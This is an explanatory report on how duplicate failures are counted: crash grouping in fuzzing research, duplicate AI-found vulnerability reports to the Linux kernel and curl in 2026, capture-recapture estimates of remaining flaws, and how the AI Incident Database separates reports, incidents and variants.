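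*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how the number of functions in the hash affects the grouping. Two functions, `f` and `g`, both call `format`, which damages a piece of text and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. If the hash uses the top three functions, every crash has the same hash, and the one defect forms one group. If it uses the top five, the hash also depends on whether `f` or `g` made the call, and the defect splits into two groups. If another faulty function also damages the text before calling `prepare`, a hash of only the top two functions puts crashes from both defects into one group.

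Stack traces also mislead when a program crashes far from the defect. The survey gives the example of a program that writes past the end of a block of memory but crashes only later, when an unrelated function tries to allocate more memory. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzing the software inside devices, has examples of both overcounting and undercounting. In the first, a single defect produces two different stack traces because an interrupt arrives later in the second run, after the program has entered one more function. In the second, two different buffers overflow and damage the same variable, so a rule based on the crash location counts one defect instead of two.

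### AFL's coverage rule

AFL, a popular fuzzer, groups crashes by which branches in the code the program took. It counts a crash as "unique" if the run took a branch that no earlier crashing run took, or missed a branch that every earlier crashing run took.

AFL counts one defect more than once when the program can reach it by several routes. In an example from Klees and colleagues, a program calls the same faulty function whether or not the input begins with the letter "a", and AFL counts two unique crashes. AFL can also count two defects as one. If two faulty lines have no branch between them, crashes at either line leave the same record, so AFL treats the second crash as a duplicate.

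The count also depends on the order of the crashes. Suppose one crash takes branch A, another takes branch B, and a third takes both. In that order, AFL counts two unique crashes, because the third takes no new branch and the first two share no branch that it could miss. If the crash that takes both comes first, AFL counts all three, because each of the others misses a branch that every earlier crash took.

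The rule overcounts partly by design. A post about AFL's internals, *implementation porn for the morbidly curious*, explains that grouping crashes by the instruction that crashed would merge unrelated bugs that crash in the same function, such as one that copies text. The developers preferred to "err on the side of verbosity". According to AFL's documentation, the count is inflated early in a run, but this "should quickly taper off".

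### Nine defects behind 57,000 "unique" crashes

Klees and colleagues tested both rules on cxxfilt, a small tool that turns compilers' internal names for C++ functions into readable ones. They fuzzed an old version with AFL and a newer variant, AFLFast, in repeated 24-hour runs, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that were unique under AFL's rule. They then built 812 versions of the program, one for each later change to its source code, and ran every input on every version. If a change stopped an input from crashing the program, they attributed the crash to the defect that the change had fixed.

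A crash can also disappear by accident, so they compiled each version with sanitizers, which add checks that report memory errors even when the program would have kept running. They also inspected the relevant changes by hand and split one large batch into five separate fixes. Nine fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs.

AFL's rule therefore overstated the number of defects by a factor of more than 6,000. Stack hashes based on the top three functions did much better but still gave about 66 groups per defect. Pooling the runs inflates AFL's figure, because AFL applies its rule separately in each run and can count the same crash again in the next. But Klees and colleagues describe one defect as producing perhaps 500 unique crashes under AFL's rule and about 46 stack hashes in a single run, which is still far more than a brief early inflation would produce.

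The table shows their results for stack hashing, with the defects in order of how many inputs triggered them.

| Defect | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other defects or unexplained crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
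| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Defects B, D and E account for 98% of the inputs. The number of hashes per defect ranges from 1 to 362 and depends only loosely on the number of crashes. Defect E caused almost as many crashes as defect D but has less than a tenth as many hashes.

Stack hashing also makes wrong merges, since about 16% of the hashes in the table also match crashes from other defects. In the earlier formula, the nine defects form 591 pieces, so missed merges add 582 groups. Wrong merges remove at most 56 groups, because the 96 shared pieces have at least 40 different hashes (defect D alone has 40). Wrong merges hardly change the total, but they can hide a rare defect. Only two inputs triggered defect G, and both have hashes that also match crashes from other defects. A developer who kept one input per hash could easily throw both away.

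Overcounting also distorts comparisons between fuzzers. AFLFast found significantly more unique crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in real defects was small and not significant (p = 0.066). Klees and colleagues checked only one program and left open whether others behave the same way. Of the 32 fuzzing papers they reviewed, seven relied on AFL's rule and seven on stack hashes.

*Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) counts distinct combinations of error type and stack trace, which it describes as the field's standard measure of unique bugs. It also uses planted defects as a stronger check.

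### Grouping by root cause

Another approach is to trace each crash back to the code that caused it. *RETracer* (Cui, Peinado and colleagues, 2016) did this for the crash reports that Microsoft collects from customers' computers. Microsoft's older tool, !analyze, usually attributed a crash to the function at the top of the stack trace, which amounts to a stack hash of one function. If that function was on a list of trusted code, the tool moved further down the trace.

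RETracer starts from the bad memory address that caused the crash and works backwards through the instructions to find the function where that address originated. Suppose `f` creates an invalid pointer, `g` passes it on, and `h` crashes trying to write to it. RETracer attributes the crash to `f`, whereas !analyze would normally attribute it to `h`. If `f` passed the same pointer to other functions that also crashed, RETracer could put all the crashes into one group.

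RETracer identified the wrong function for 22 of 140 defects that Microsoft had already fixed, and !analyze did so for 73. Cui and colleagues accepted a function as correct if the fix had changed it, a function it called, or another function in the same class. These error counts measure how well the tools identify the faulty code, but not how many groups they make for each defect.

The best evidence about grouping comes from a case in Internet Explorer. The crashes occurred in a core Windows module that !analyze treats as free of bugs, so it attributed them to whatever other modules were in the stack traces and split millions of crashes into many groups. RETracer put them all into one. The fuzzing survey describes the crashes as Internet Explorer bugs, but Cui and colleagues traced them to malware that corrupted the stack while removing itself from memory. RETracer had attributed the crashes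 to a Windows function that was not at fault, but its grouping was correct and led the investigators to the cause.

RETracer can still split one defect into several groups. If one part of a program stores a bad pointer and several functions running in parallel read it, the backward search may stop at each of those functions and create a group for each. RETracer can also merge defects, because it may blame the same function for two separate mistakes within it. In one sample of 590,282 crash reports, it identified a function to blame for only 48%, and Microsoft used the older tool for the rest.

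### Purity and inverse purity

A researcher who knows the true cause of every crash can score the groups as well as the total. Purity is high when each group contains crashes from a single defect, so wrong merges lower it. Inverse purity is high when the crashes from each defect stay together, so missed merges lower it. Let N be the number of crashes, Lᵢ the set caused by defect i, and Cⱼ the set in group j. Then

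purity = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ |Lᵢ ∩ Cⱼ|, and inverse purity = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Lᵢ ∩ Cⱼ|.

Suppose defect A causes six crashes and defect B causes four. A tool makes three groups, the first with four crashes from A, the second with two from A and one from B, and the third with three from B. Purity is the share of crashes that come from the most common defect in their group, which is (4 + 2 + 3) / 10 = 90%. Inverse purity is the share of crashes that are in the group with the most crashes from their defect, which is (4 + 3) / 10 = 70%.

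Either score is easy to maximise alone. Giving every crash its own group makes purity 100%, and putting all crashes into one group makes inverse purity 100%.

### GPTrace

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge how similar crashes are. It takes three texts for each crash: the full stack trace, a shorter version without the values passed to each function, and the report from a sanitizer. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar texts. GPTrace scales the three embeddings to the same length, adds them, and groups crashes whose sums are close together.

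A threshold sets how close crashes must be to share a group, and GPTrace tries many values. It keeps the groupings with the densest and most stable groups, then picks the one with the fewest groups, which favours merging. Herter and colleagues argue that if a group mixes two defects and developers fix only one, the other will probably crash the program again. That is reasonable for a team that keeps fuzzing, but it doesn't help someone who needs a correct count now.

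The GPTrace evaluation used about 327,000 crashes from 14 programs with 50 known defects. The count of defects had itself needed deduplication. The original benchmark had 61 labels, but some shared a cause and one contained only inputs already present under other labels. Removing these duplicates left 54 defects, and crashes for four of them could not be reproduced.

The table shows the total number of groups across all 14 programs and the average scores per program. Crashwalk hashes stack traces. DeFault groups crashes by the blocks of code most closely associated with crashing, and Igor compares simplified maps of each crash's route through the program.

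| Method | Groups for 50 defects | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | 75 | 98% | 94% |
| Crashwalk | 1,213 | 98% | 69% |
| DeFault | 28 | 82% | 97% |
| Igor | 40 | 78% | 83% |

GPTrace's total is 50% too high, while Crashwalk's is 24 times the true number. Much of the excess comes from xmllint, a program that checks XML files. It has 8 defects, which GPTrace divided into 22 groups and Crashwalk into 825. The other programs have 42 defects in total, for which GPTrace produced 53 groups and Crashwalk 388. GPTrace found the right number for seven programs, although four have only one defect.

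Igor's total is the closest to 50, but its purity is the lowest. For pdftoppm, a program that converts PDF files to images, Igor made three groups for three defects, but purity was only 65%. GPTrace also got one total right by accident, making six groups for the six defects in tiffcp, which copies image files, with a purity of 85%. At least one of these six groups must therefore mix defects, and at least one defect must have crashes in several groups.

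Purity can also be high when a grouping hides most of the defects. For the audio program sox, tested on WAV files, DeFault put all the crashes from five defects into one group. Its purity was still 95%, because one defect caused 95% of the crashes. GPTrace's eight groups had a purity of 100%, but on the F-measure, which combines purity and inverse purity, GPTrace scored only 71% and DeFault scored 93%. GPTrace scored lower because it split a common defect. Hiding four defects barely lowered DeFault's score, because together they caused only 5% of the crashes.

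GPTrace's results on xmllint depend heavily on its set-up. It put all eight defects into one group when run with either of two other embedding models, or without the shorter stack traces. Herter and colleagues caution that the language model had probably seen information about these well-known programs in training, so GPTrace could do worse on new ones. They wrote their own version of DeFault because the original code is not public, so their scores for it may not match those of the original.

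### A benchmark that accepts double counting

Researchers sometimes do not know the true number of bugs. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models find bugs in 43 open-source projects. Each of its 77 challenges contains at least one known defect, but models often find others, so the score depends on how many distinct crashes a model can produce.

A crash's signature consists of the type of fault and up to three function names from the stack trace, excluding functions from the testing tools or the system. The benchmark runs each input three times and counts it only if all three runs crash with the same signature. This excludes some real defects. For example, a function that calls itself endlessly may run out of memory at a different point each time, so its signature varies between runs.

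Sheng and colleagues say that their signature "favors stability over root-cause identification". Finding the cause of every crash by hand would take too much work, so they accept that they may count one defect several times if the program reaches it through different functions. They also leave out the repaired versions of the programs so that scores do not depend on whether developers' fixes were complete, but this means they cannot use the fixes to check how many defects the signatures represent.

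The score counts at most three signatures per challenge, to limit the effect of double counting. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 signatures in one challenge based on FlatBuffers, a library for storing data, and only three counted. Those 11 could come from one defect or several. Without the limit, the total score would rise by 33% for Opus 4.8, 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The ranking would stay the same, but Opus 4.8's lead over the other two would grow. That larger lead could come partly from splitting one defect into several signatures and partly from real defects that the limit excludes.

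### Why crashes are easier to group

A crash leaves a trace that a program can read, whereas bug tracker users may describe the same fault in different words, and a jailbreak leaves no comparable trace. Developers can also rerun the crashing input after a fix. If one small, correct fix stops two crashes, they almost certainly have the same cause.

*PatchIsland* (2026) describes a system that uses this test during fuzzing. AI agents write a patch for a crash, and the system tries the patch on other crashes and treats any that it stops as duplicates. The developers entered the system in AIxCC, a competition in finding and repairing vulnerabilities, where the organisers had planted defects and written their own patches. Afterwards, the developers ran their 122 crashing inputs against the organisers' patches and traced 99 of them to 33 planted defects, so counting each of those inputs as a separate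 bug would have tripled the total.

The test works only if someone can write a patch. PatchIsland failed to repair two defects, so their 17 crashing inputs remained separate. One patch can also fix several defects that were counted separately. In the program shadowsocks, one function read past the end of its data when checking for the words "true", "false" and "null". The organisers had planted these as three defects, but PatchIsland fixed them with one patch. The CVE rule on independent repair would suggest three vulnerabilities, although a developer might see one mistake repeated three times. The PatchIsland paper calls such decisions "extremely subjective".

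Other patches stop the crash without repairing the defect, such as one that caught the error and returned an empty result. Such a patch could also stop crashes from unrelated defects and make them look like duplicates. Ten of the 14 patches for defects that the organisers had not planted were wrong, compared with 1 of the 28 for planted defects. The planted defects came with tests of the program's normal behaviour, which made bad patches easier to reject. Klees and colleagues had less of this problem because they used fixes by cxxfilt's own developers and inspected each one by hand.

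## The same security flaws found many times by AI: Linux and curl in 2026

A team running a fuzzer can group its crashes before anyone else sees them. But in 2026, many people who did not know of each other used AI models to search the same open-source programs for security flaws, and they sent their findings to the same few developers. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, soon complained about duplicates. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, published some of the best figures on what the reports contained.

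### The Linux kernel security list

Anyone who finds a security flaw in the Linux kernel can report it privately to a small group of developers through a mailing list. Willison (2026) quotes a comment by the kernel developer Willy Tarreau, who recalls that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, and perhaps ten a week over the following year. This increase consisted of "AI slop", worthless reports written by language models. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and the group had to bring in more developers. It was also seeing duplicates every day, which Tarreau says had never happened before.

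Five to ten reports a day is 35 to 70 a week, more than ten times the rate two years earlier. The number of distinct flaws must have risen less than that, because some of the new reports are duplicates, though Tarreau did not say how many.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, made the same complaint on 17 May when he announced a test version of Linux 7.1. LWN.net's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4* (2026) quotes him calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blaming "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Developers spent their time forwarding reports to the right person, or replying that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

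The list is private, which made this worse. *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out that people who write to the list cannot see what others have already sent. Users of a public bug tracker can at least search before they file.

On 3 May, Tarreau had proposed new documentation to separate security bugs from ordinary ones. Torvalds replied that the kernel should go further and treat every security bug found with AI as public. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, agreed, citing the number of duplicates. He also argued that AI companies feed their models' output back into later runs, so the findings are public anyway. He gave no evidence for this, and the duplicates can be explained without it, since two people who run the same tool on the same code can easily get the same result. Peisach (2026),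 in *Documentation*, quotes both messages and objects that announcing a flaw draws attention to something few people knew about. He asks whether the rule could be temporary, because a program has a finite number of bugs.

The Linux kernel documentation already included the rule when Torvalds made his announcement. Its *Security bugs* page requires anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Reporters should still keep the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, out of public messages.

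The number of reports also depends partly on how kernel developers divide their work. According to the Linux kernel documentation, someone who finds similar flaws in several parts of the kernel should normally send a separate message about each, because different people will work on them at different times. Closely related problems can go in one message if the same developers expect to fix them with a single change. The documentation also states that a significant share of reports describe bugs that developers have already fixed, and that most of the bugs that reach the security team are ordinary bugs rather than security flaws.

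### Rediscovery during an embargo

Developers often keep a flaw secret, or under embargo, until they have released a fix. Lang, who works on cryptography at the Linux company Red Hat, reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that several independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws before the embargo ended. If two well-meaning groups can find the same flaw, an attacker with a similar model probably can too.

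In the same email discussion, Bachmeyer (2026) concluded that developers should refuse embargoes for flaws found with language models, since secrecy slows repairs and may protect nobody. A participant posting as ROI AI, from a sales address, disagreed and doubted that duplicates were common. They had reported a dozen or so flaws to one major project, and nobody had called any a duplicate. This is weak evidence, because if 10% of reports were duplicates, a batch of 12 would still contain none about 28% of the time. Bachmeyer also suspected that many projects no longer reply to AI-generated reports they reject.

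ROI AI added that duplicates, if they did occur, would help developers decide what to fix first. Bachmeyer partly agreed, because a flaw that several people report is probably easy to find and needs a quick fix. Developers lose that information if they discard duplicates without recording them.

Valsorda used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, and told new members that they owed reporters a prompt answer in return for the reporters' rare knowledge and discretion. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that neither is worth much now that language models find "more or less the same bugs for everyone", and that the hard part is deciding which findings are real.

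### How many reports to curl are distinct flaws

Curl runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended payments for vulnerability reports early in 2026 because so many were made up. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that by October the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI, and that made-up ones had practically disappeared since the spring.

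The curl project published 24 vulnerabilities with its release of 14 October, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026. About ten new reports a day then arrived over a weekend and the following days. By the newsletter of 24 October, the developers had confirmed another 13 vulnerabilities.

Stenberg did not give a figure for duplicates. The slides for his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), mention duplicates and people who run the same tools, and he warns reporters that the team may already have seen their problem seven times. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In a post collected with *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) expected duplicates to be more common than usual when it reopened, because people would have been saving up their findings. His newsletter of 8 August reports only seven submissions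 in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. This suggests that few people were waiting with the same findings, but it doesn't show that duplicates were rare, because some people may have lost interest during the pause.

Most of the difference between the number of reports and the number of vulnerabilities at curl seems to come from disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg has published results for two batches of findings from Anthropic's models. The first came from a scan with the model Mythos in May, and the second came in November from OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects at their request.

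| Batch | Reported as vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

In the November batch, 41 of 45 reports identified a real problem, but only five of these were vulnerabilities and the other 36 were ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, calls this 80% share of ordinary bugs unusually high, compared with an average of about 43% for reports earlier in the year. One report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Neither breakdown has a category for duplicates, so the drop from 45 reports to five vulnerabilities does not mean that the developers merged the other 40.

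GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot, codenamed MDASH, on six open-source projects. It began with thousands of unchecked AI findings and ended with 99 private reports that had passed review. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes this filtering as a way to spare developers work. The drop doesn't measure duplication, because review also removes false or harmless findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. At curl's rates, most of the rest could turn out to be ordinary bugs, though the share probably varies a lot between projects.

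The number of reports also depends on how curl handles them. On 26 October, the project began taking reports of low and medium severity on GitHub, where anyone can read them, and kept only the more serious ones on HackerOne, a private reporting service. If someone sends a minor flaw to HackerOne, the developers close the report and ask for it again on GitHub, so adding the totals from the two sites would count that flaw twice. The 45 findings in the November batch arrived in a single email, and Stenberg made each one a separate GitHub issue. In his newsletter of 5 December, he wrote that reports are now harder to count and that another 25 findings from the scanner were waiting until after the next release.

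### Whether duplicates inflate the number of CVEs

Under the CVE Program's rule on independent repair, two flaws get separate identifiers if developers could fix one without fixing the other. If three people report that a program reads past the end of a cookie, they have found one flaw, and it gets one identifier. If one of them finds the same kind of mistake in the code for reading dates, and that code needs its own repair, that flaw gets a second identifier. A flaw in a shared library normally gets only one identifier, however many products contain the library.

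The number of people who find a flaw therefore does not directly affect the total. A duplicate report raises it only if someone misses the match and assigns a second identifier. This is unlikely within curl, because the project assigns its own identifiers under the CVE Program and the same small team reads all the reports.

This mistake is more likely when two organisations receive the same finding separately. When they notice, the program can mark one identifier as rejected. An analyst should leave rejected identifiers out of the count, but some duplicates may go unnoticed.

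AI can also raise the total in ways the rules allow. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl publishes vulnerabilities and their fixes, researchers use AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fixes. If a released fix is incomplete, the remaining flaw usually gets a new identifier. One programming mistake can then produce two entries, although neither is a duplicate.

The threshold for calling something a vulnerability probably matters more. According to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments*, developers treat a reported vulnerability as an ordinary bug, with no CVE, if they judge the risk to be less than low. In one case, curl wrongly accepted a certificate, but only if the address began with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. The developers fixed the bug but declined to assign a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes,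 and it sided with curl in June 2026.

Stenberg considered refusing identifiers for all low-severity flaws, but expected that reporters would appeal and someone else would assign the identifiers. Instead, the project has gradually raised its requirements for assigning them. This lowers the count without making curl safer, so the figures for late 2026 are not quite comparable with earlier ones.

Even with stricter requirements, curl's total rose much faster than its developers had expected. In May they projected about 55 CVEs for the year. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 18 September 2026 that they had already published 45 and had at least 20 more on the way. By mid-November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities. Duplicates alone could explain the excess over the projection only if a small team had assigned a second CVE number to at least 26 flaws without noticing. More intensive searching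 is a much more likely explanation. In his slides, Stenberg lists large numbers of fixes in other software in the spring of 2026, such as 127 in Chrome, up from 30, and notes that "these bugs already existed".

We can't tell from the curl figures how many duplicates are in the CVE total for all software, since that depends mostly on how often separate organisations assign their own CVE numbers to the same flaw. To find out, someone would have to sample the 2026 entries and search for others with the same cause. Until then, a rise in CVEs is better evidence of more searching than of software getting worse.

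### Estimating how many flaws remain

Duplicates also contain information about the flaws that nobody has reported. Biologists use a similar idea to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture-recapture. For two people searching the same program, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

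where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws that each person finds and m is the number they both find.

Suppose the first finder finds 50 flaws, the second finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The second finder found 20 of the first finder's 50, or 40%. If the second finder's 40 flaws are also 40% of all the flaws in the program, the program has 100 flaws. Together the two finders found 50 + 40 − 20 = 70 distinct flaws, so about 30 remain.

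The estimate depends heavily on which entries in the two lists are linked. The table shows how it changes if the person comparing the lists misses half of the true matches, or finds them all but also links five pairs of different flaws.

| Links between the lists | Shared flaws (m) | Distinct flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 20 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
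| Half of the matches missed | 10 | 80 | 200 | 120 |
| Five wrong links added | 25 | 65 | 80 | 15 |

Missing half of the matches raises the count of distinct flaws by only 14%, but it doubles the estimated total and quadruples the estimated number not yet found. The five wrong links lower the count by 7% and the estimated total by 20%. Links accurate enough to count known flaws may therefore be much too inaccurate to estimate how many remain unknown.

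Chance adds to the uncertainty even when every duplicate is linked correctly. If two independent finders found 50 and 40 of 100 flaws, they would typically share 15 to 25, and the estimated total would range from 133 down to 80.

The method also assumes that the finders work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. People who use the same AI tools break both assumptions. Suppose a program has 150 flaws, of which 50 are easy for the available tools and 100 are hard. Each finder has an 80% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each finds 40 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, 50 in all. They share 32 of the easy flaws (80% of 80% of 50) and one hard flaw (10% of 10% of 100). The estimate is

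50 × 50 / 33 ≈ 76,

about half of the true number. The finders have 67 distinct flaws between them, so the formula suggests that nine remain, when there are really 83. In the extreme case, two people run the same tool and get the same 50 results. The estimate is then 50, with nothing left to find, whatever the program actually contains.

Linking errors can hide this problem. If the person comparing the lists in the last example finds only 17 of the 33 matches, the estimate rises to 147, which is almost exactly right because two large errors cancel out. No one could tell this from the result alone.

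The searches of curl were not independent either. Researchers who look for mistakes similar to each newly published vulnerability all search in the same places. The Mythos scan in May used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to search for variants. Searching this way increases the overlap between finders and lowers the estimate.

Other circumstances push the estimate up. Before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Mythos could not rediscover those bugs, because they were no longer in the code. Comparing its list with the earlier ones would show little overlap and give a huge estimate, so the two searches need to cover the same version of a program. Different models may also look for different kinds of flaws, which would reduce the overlap too. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith,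 2026) describes a case that seems at odds with the kernel developers' experience, though a single comparison is weak evidence against it.

An estimate based on reports from people who share tools is best read as a minimum, and only if nearly all duplicate reports are linked. Comparing an AI scan with a human audit of the same version would probably be more useful, because the two are less likely to miss the same flaws.

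### Older estimates of rediscovery

Long before AI could find many security flaws, researchers tried to measure how often different people find the same one. The question mattered to governments, which sometimes keep a flaw secret so that their intelligence agencies can exploit it. If others rarely find the same flaw, keeping it secret harms the public less.

Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often separate parties find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the research institute RAND examined more than 200 secret flaws and the tools for exploiting them. They estimated that outsiders find and publicly disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mainly from the browsers Chrome and Firefox and the phone system Android. They concluded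 that at least two parties independently discover 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year, and 13.9% of Android vulnerabilities within 60 days.

Herr and his co-authors published a revised version of *Taking Stock* in July 2017, after critics questioned the data in the first. The two studies disagree partly because they could observe different things. The RAND figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret, so it probably understates total rediscovery. The flaws RAND studied also came from people who wanted ones that would stay hidden, and these may be harder to find than average. *Taking Stock* relied on developers' records of duplicate reports. Duplicates that developers failed to link would lower its rate, while linked reports that were not independent would raise it. Its sources also covered heavily searched programs, where rediscovery is presumably more common.

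Both rates imply few duplicates within a short embargo. Kernel developers allow a delay of at most 14 days once they have a fix. If rediscoveries were spread evenly over time, someone else would find and disclose about one flaw in 450 during those two weeks at the RAND rate. The 60-day figure for Android implies about one in 30. Lang's message suggests that rediscovery had become more common by 2026, but he did not say how many flaws Red Hat had under embargo, so his message provides no rate to compare with the older ones.

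## The AI Incident Database: reports, incidents and variants

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, counts events, whereas bug trackers and the CVE Program try to count faults. Its editors rarely have access to the software involved, so they work from news articles, court filings and official notices. They give each event a record with a number, called an incident ID, and attach every report of the event to that record.

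Most reports in the database cover an incident that another report already covers. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a snapshot from 28 October 2024 with 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. If the first report of each incident is new, the other 2,990, or 79%, are redundant for counting, compared with 10% in Eclipse. Few of the redundant reports in the database are likely to be rediscoveries, since news outlets often pick up stories from each other. The editors also collect these reports on purpose, because a later article may add facts.

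Because so many reports are redundant, failing to link even a small share of them inflates the incident count. If the editors' links in the snapshot are right, mistakenly giving 5% of the redundant reports separate records would have raised the number of incidents by 18%. In Eclipse, the same error rate would raise the number of defects by only 0.6%.

### How editors place a new report

An editor first checks that the report describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor require a specific event, harm or near harm, and an AI system without which the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. An outage that only inconveniences thousands of chatbot users does not qualify.

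The editor then searches the records for the names of the companies, systems, places and court cases in the report, including alternative spellings. If the report is about an event already on record, the editor attaches it to that incident.

Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A local report describes the obstruction, and a regulator later announces an investigation. The announcement responds to the same event, so it belongs with the existing incident. A later lawsuit, recall, fine or apology also belongs there, as does an article that corrects the number of victims. In a real case from the database, Incident 1543, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.

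Suppose that a month later, another robotaxi with the same software blocks an ambulance in a different city. This is a separate event, but the editor can record it as a variant of the first if the system is the same and the causes and harms are substantially similar. If the second robotaxi comes from a different company, the system is different, so the editor creates a new incident. The editor may also link the two as "related incidents", which share something important, such as a company, a mechanism or a lawsuit, but do not meet all the conditions for a variant.

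If a researcher shows that robotaxis could fail to recognise sirens, but nobody describes an actual obstruction, the editor files the research as an issue. An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected, so it does not count as an incident.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists two delivery robot crashes in Chicago. A Serve Robotics robot hit a bus shelter on 22 March 2026 (Incident 1567), and a Coco robot hit a bus shelter two days later (Incident 1568). The crashes are very similar, but the second is not a variant of the first because they involved different companies' robots.

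Some documents are harder to classify as either new incidents or additional reports. A recall is usually a response to known events, but the notice may also mention previously unreported collisions, which can become new incidents. Incident 711 is about a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Under the current rules, an investigation of accidents already on record would normally be an additional report.

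Duplicates are easy to miss. Someone who thinks an event is new leaves the incident ID field on the submission form blank, so a failed search can lead to a second record of the same event. Atherton and McGregor tell editors who are unsure to keep the report and ask for a review rather than guess. They also advise editors to prefer a related-incident link to a variant if either system is unknown. This reduces the risk of joining events with different causes, but it can also leave variants as separate incidents.

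### Why the database has variants

By late 2022, the database had more than 300 incidents, and its editors expected some AI systems to produce far more events than they could process. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If the system repeatedly misidentified Palestinians and people reported every case, the editors would have to decide whether each one was a new incident. Every new incident takes an editor's time and creates more work for the people who investigate and classify it.

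Models that generate text and images make the problem worse, because they can produce thousands of unreported incidents with the same causes and similar harms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) calls this multiplicity and points out that when millions of people use a language model, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of them.

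McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed that editors collect such events as variants under the first similar incident. They extended the numbering so that people could still cite each event. For example, AIID:23.4 would be variant 4 of Incident 23 in the AI Incident Database. A variant shares the original incident's number, so it does not increase the count of incident IDs.

The 2022 definition of a variant required the same causative factors, but the October 2026 guide requires only "substantially similar" ones. Read literally, the newer wording lets editors treat more events as variants, which would lower the number of incidents.

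Editors may create a new incident for an event that qualifies as a variant if grouping it with the first incident would hide differences in the people, places or official responses involved, or the event's historical importance. The number of incident IDs therefore depends partly on editors' judgment.

As a result, incident IDs can represent very different amounts of harm. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. Incident 1547 covers Waymo robotaxis that entered closed construction zones in Arizona and California. By contrast, the database has separate incidents for lawyers who submitted false citations in different court cases, including 1533, 1555, 1576 and 1577. Several of these cases may have the same basic cause, a language model that makes up sources, but they involve different lawyers, courts and penalties.

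### Articles, events and causes

Two failures with the same cause are duplicates in a bug tracker, but the AI Incident Database treats them as two events because each may have harmed different people.

Suppose one company's robotaxis block ambulances in three cities. In the first two, the software fails to recognise a siren. In the third, a robotaxi follows an outdated map into a narrow street and cannot get out of the way. The table shows three ways of counting these cases.

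| | First city | Second city | Third city | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and official notices | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Events | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Causes | Missed siren | Missed siren | Outdated map | 2 |

All three totals are correct, but they measure different things. The ten reports show how much attention the obstructions received, the three events show how often ambulances were blocked, and the two causes show how many faults the company has to repair.

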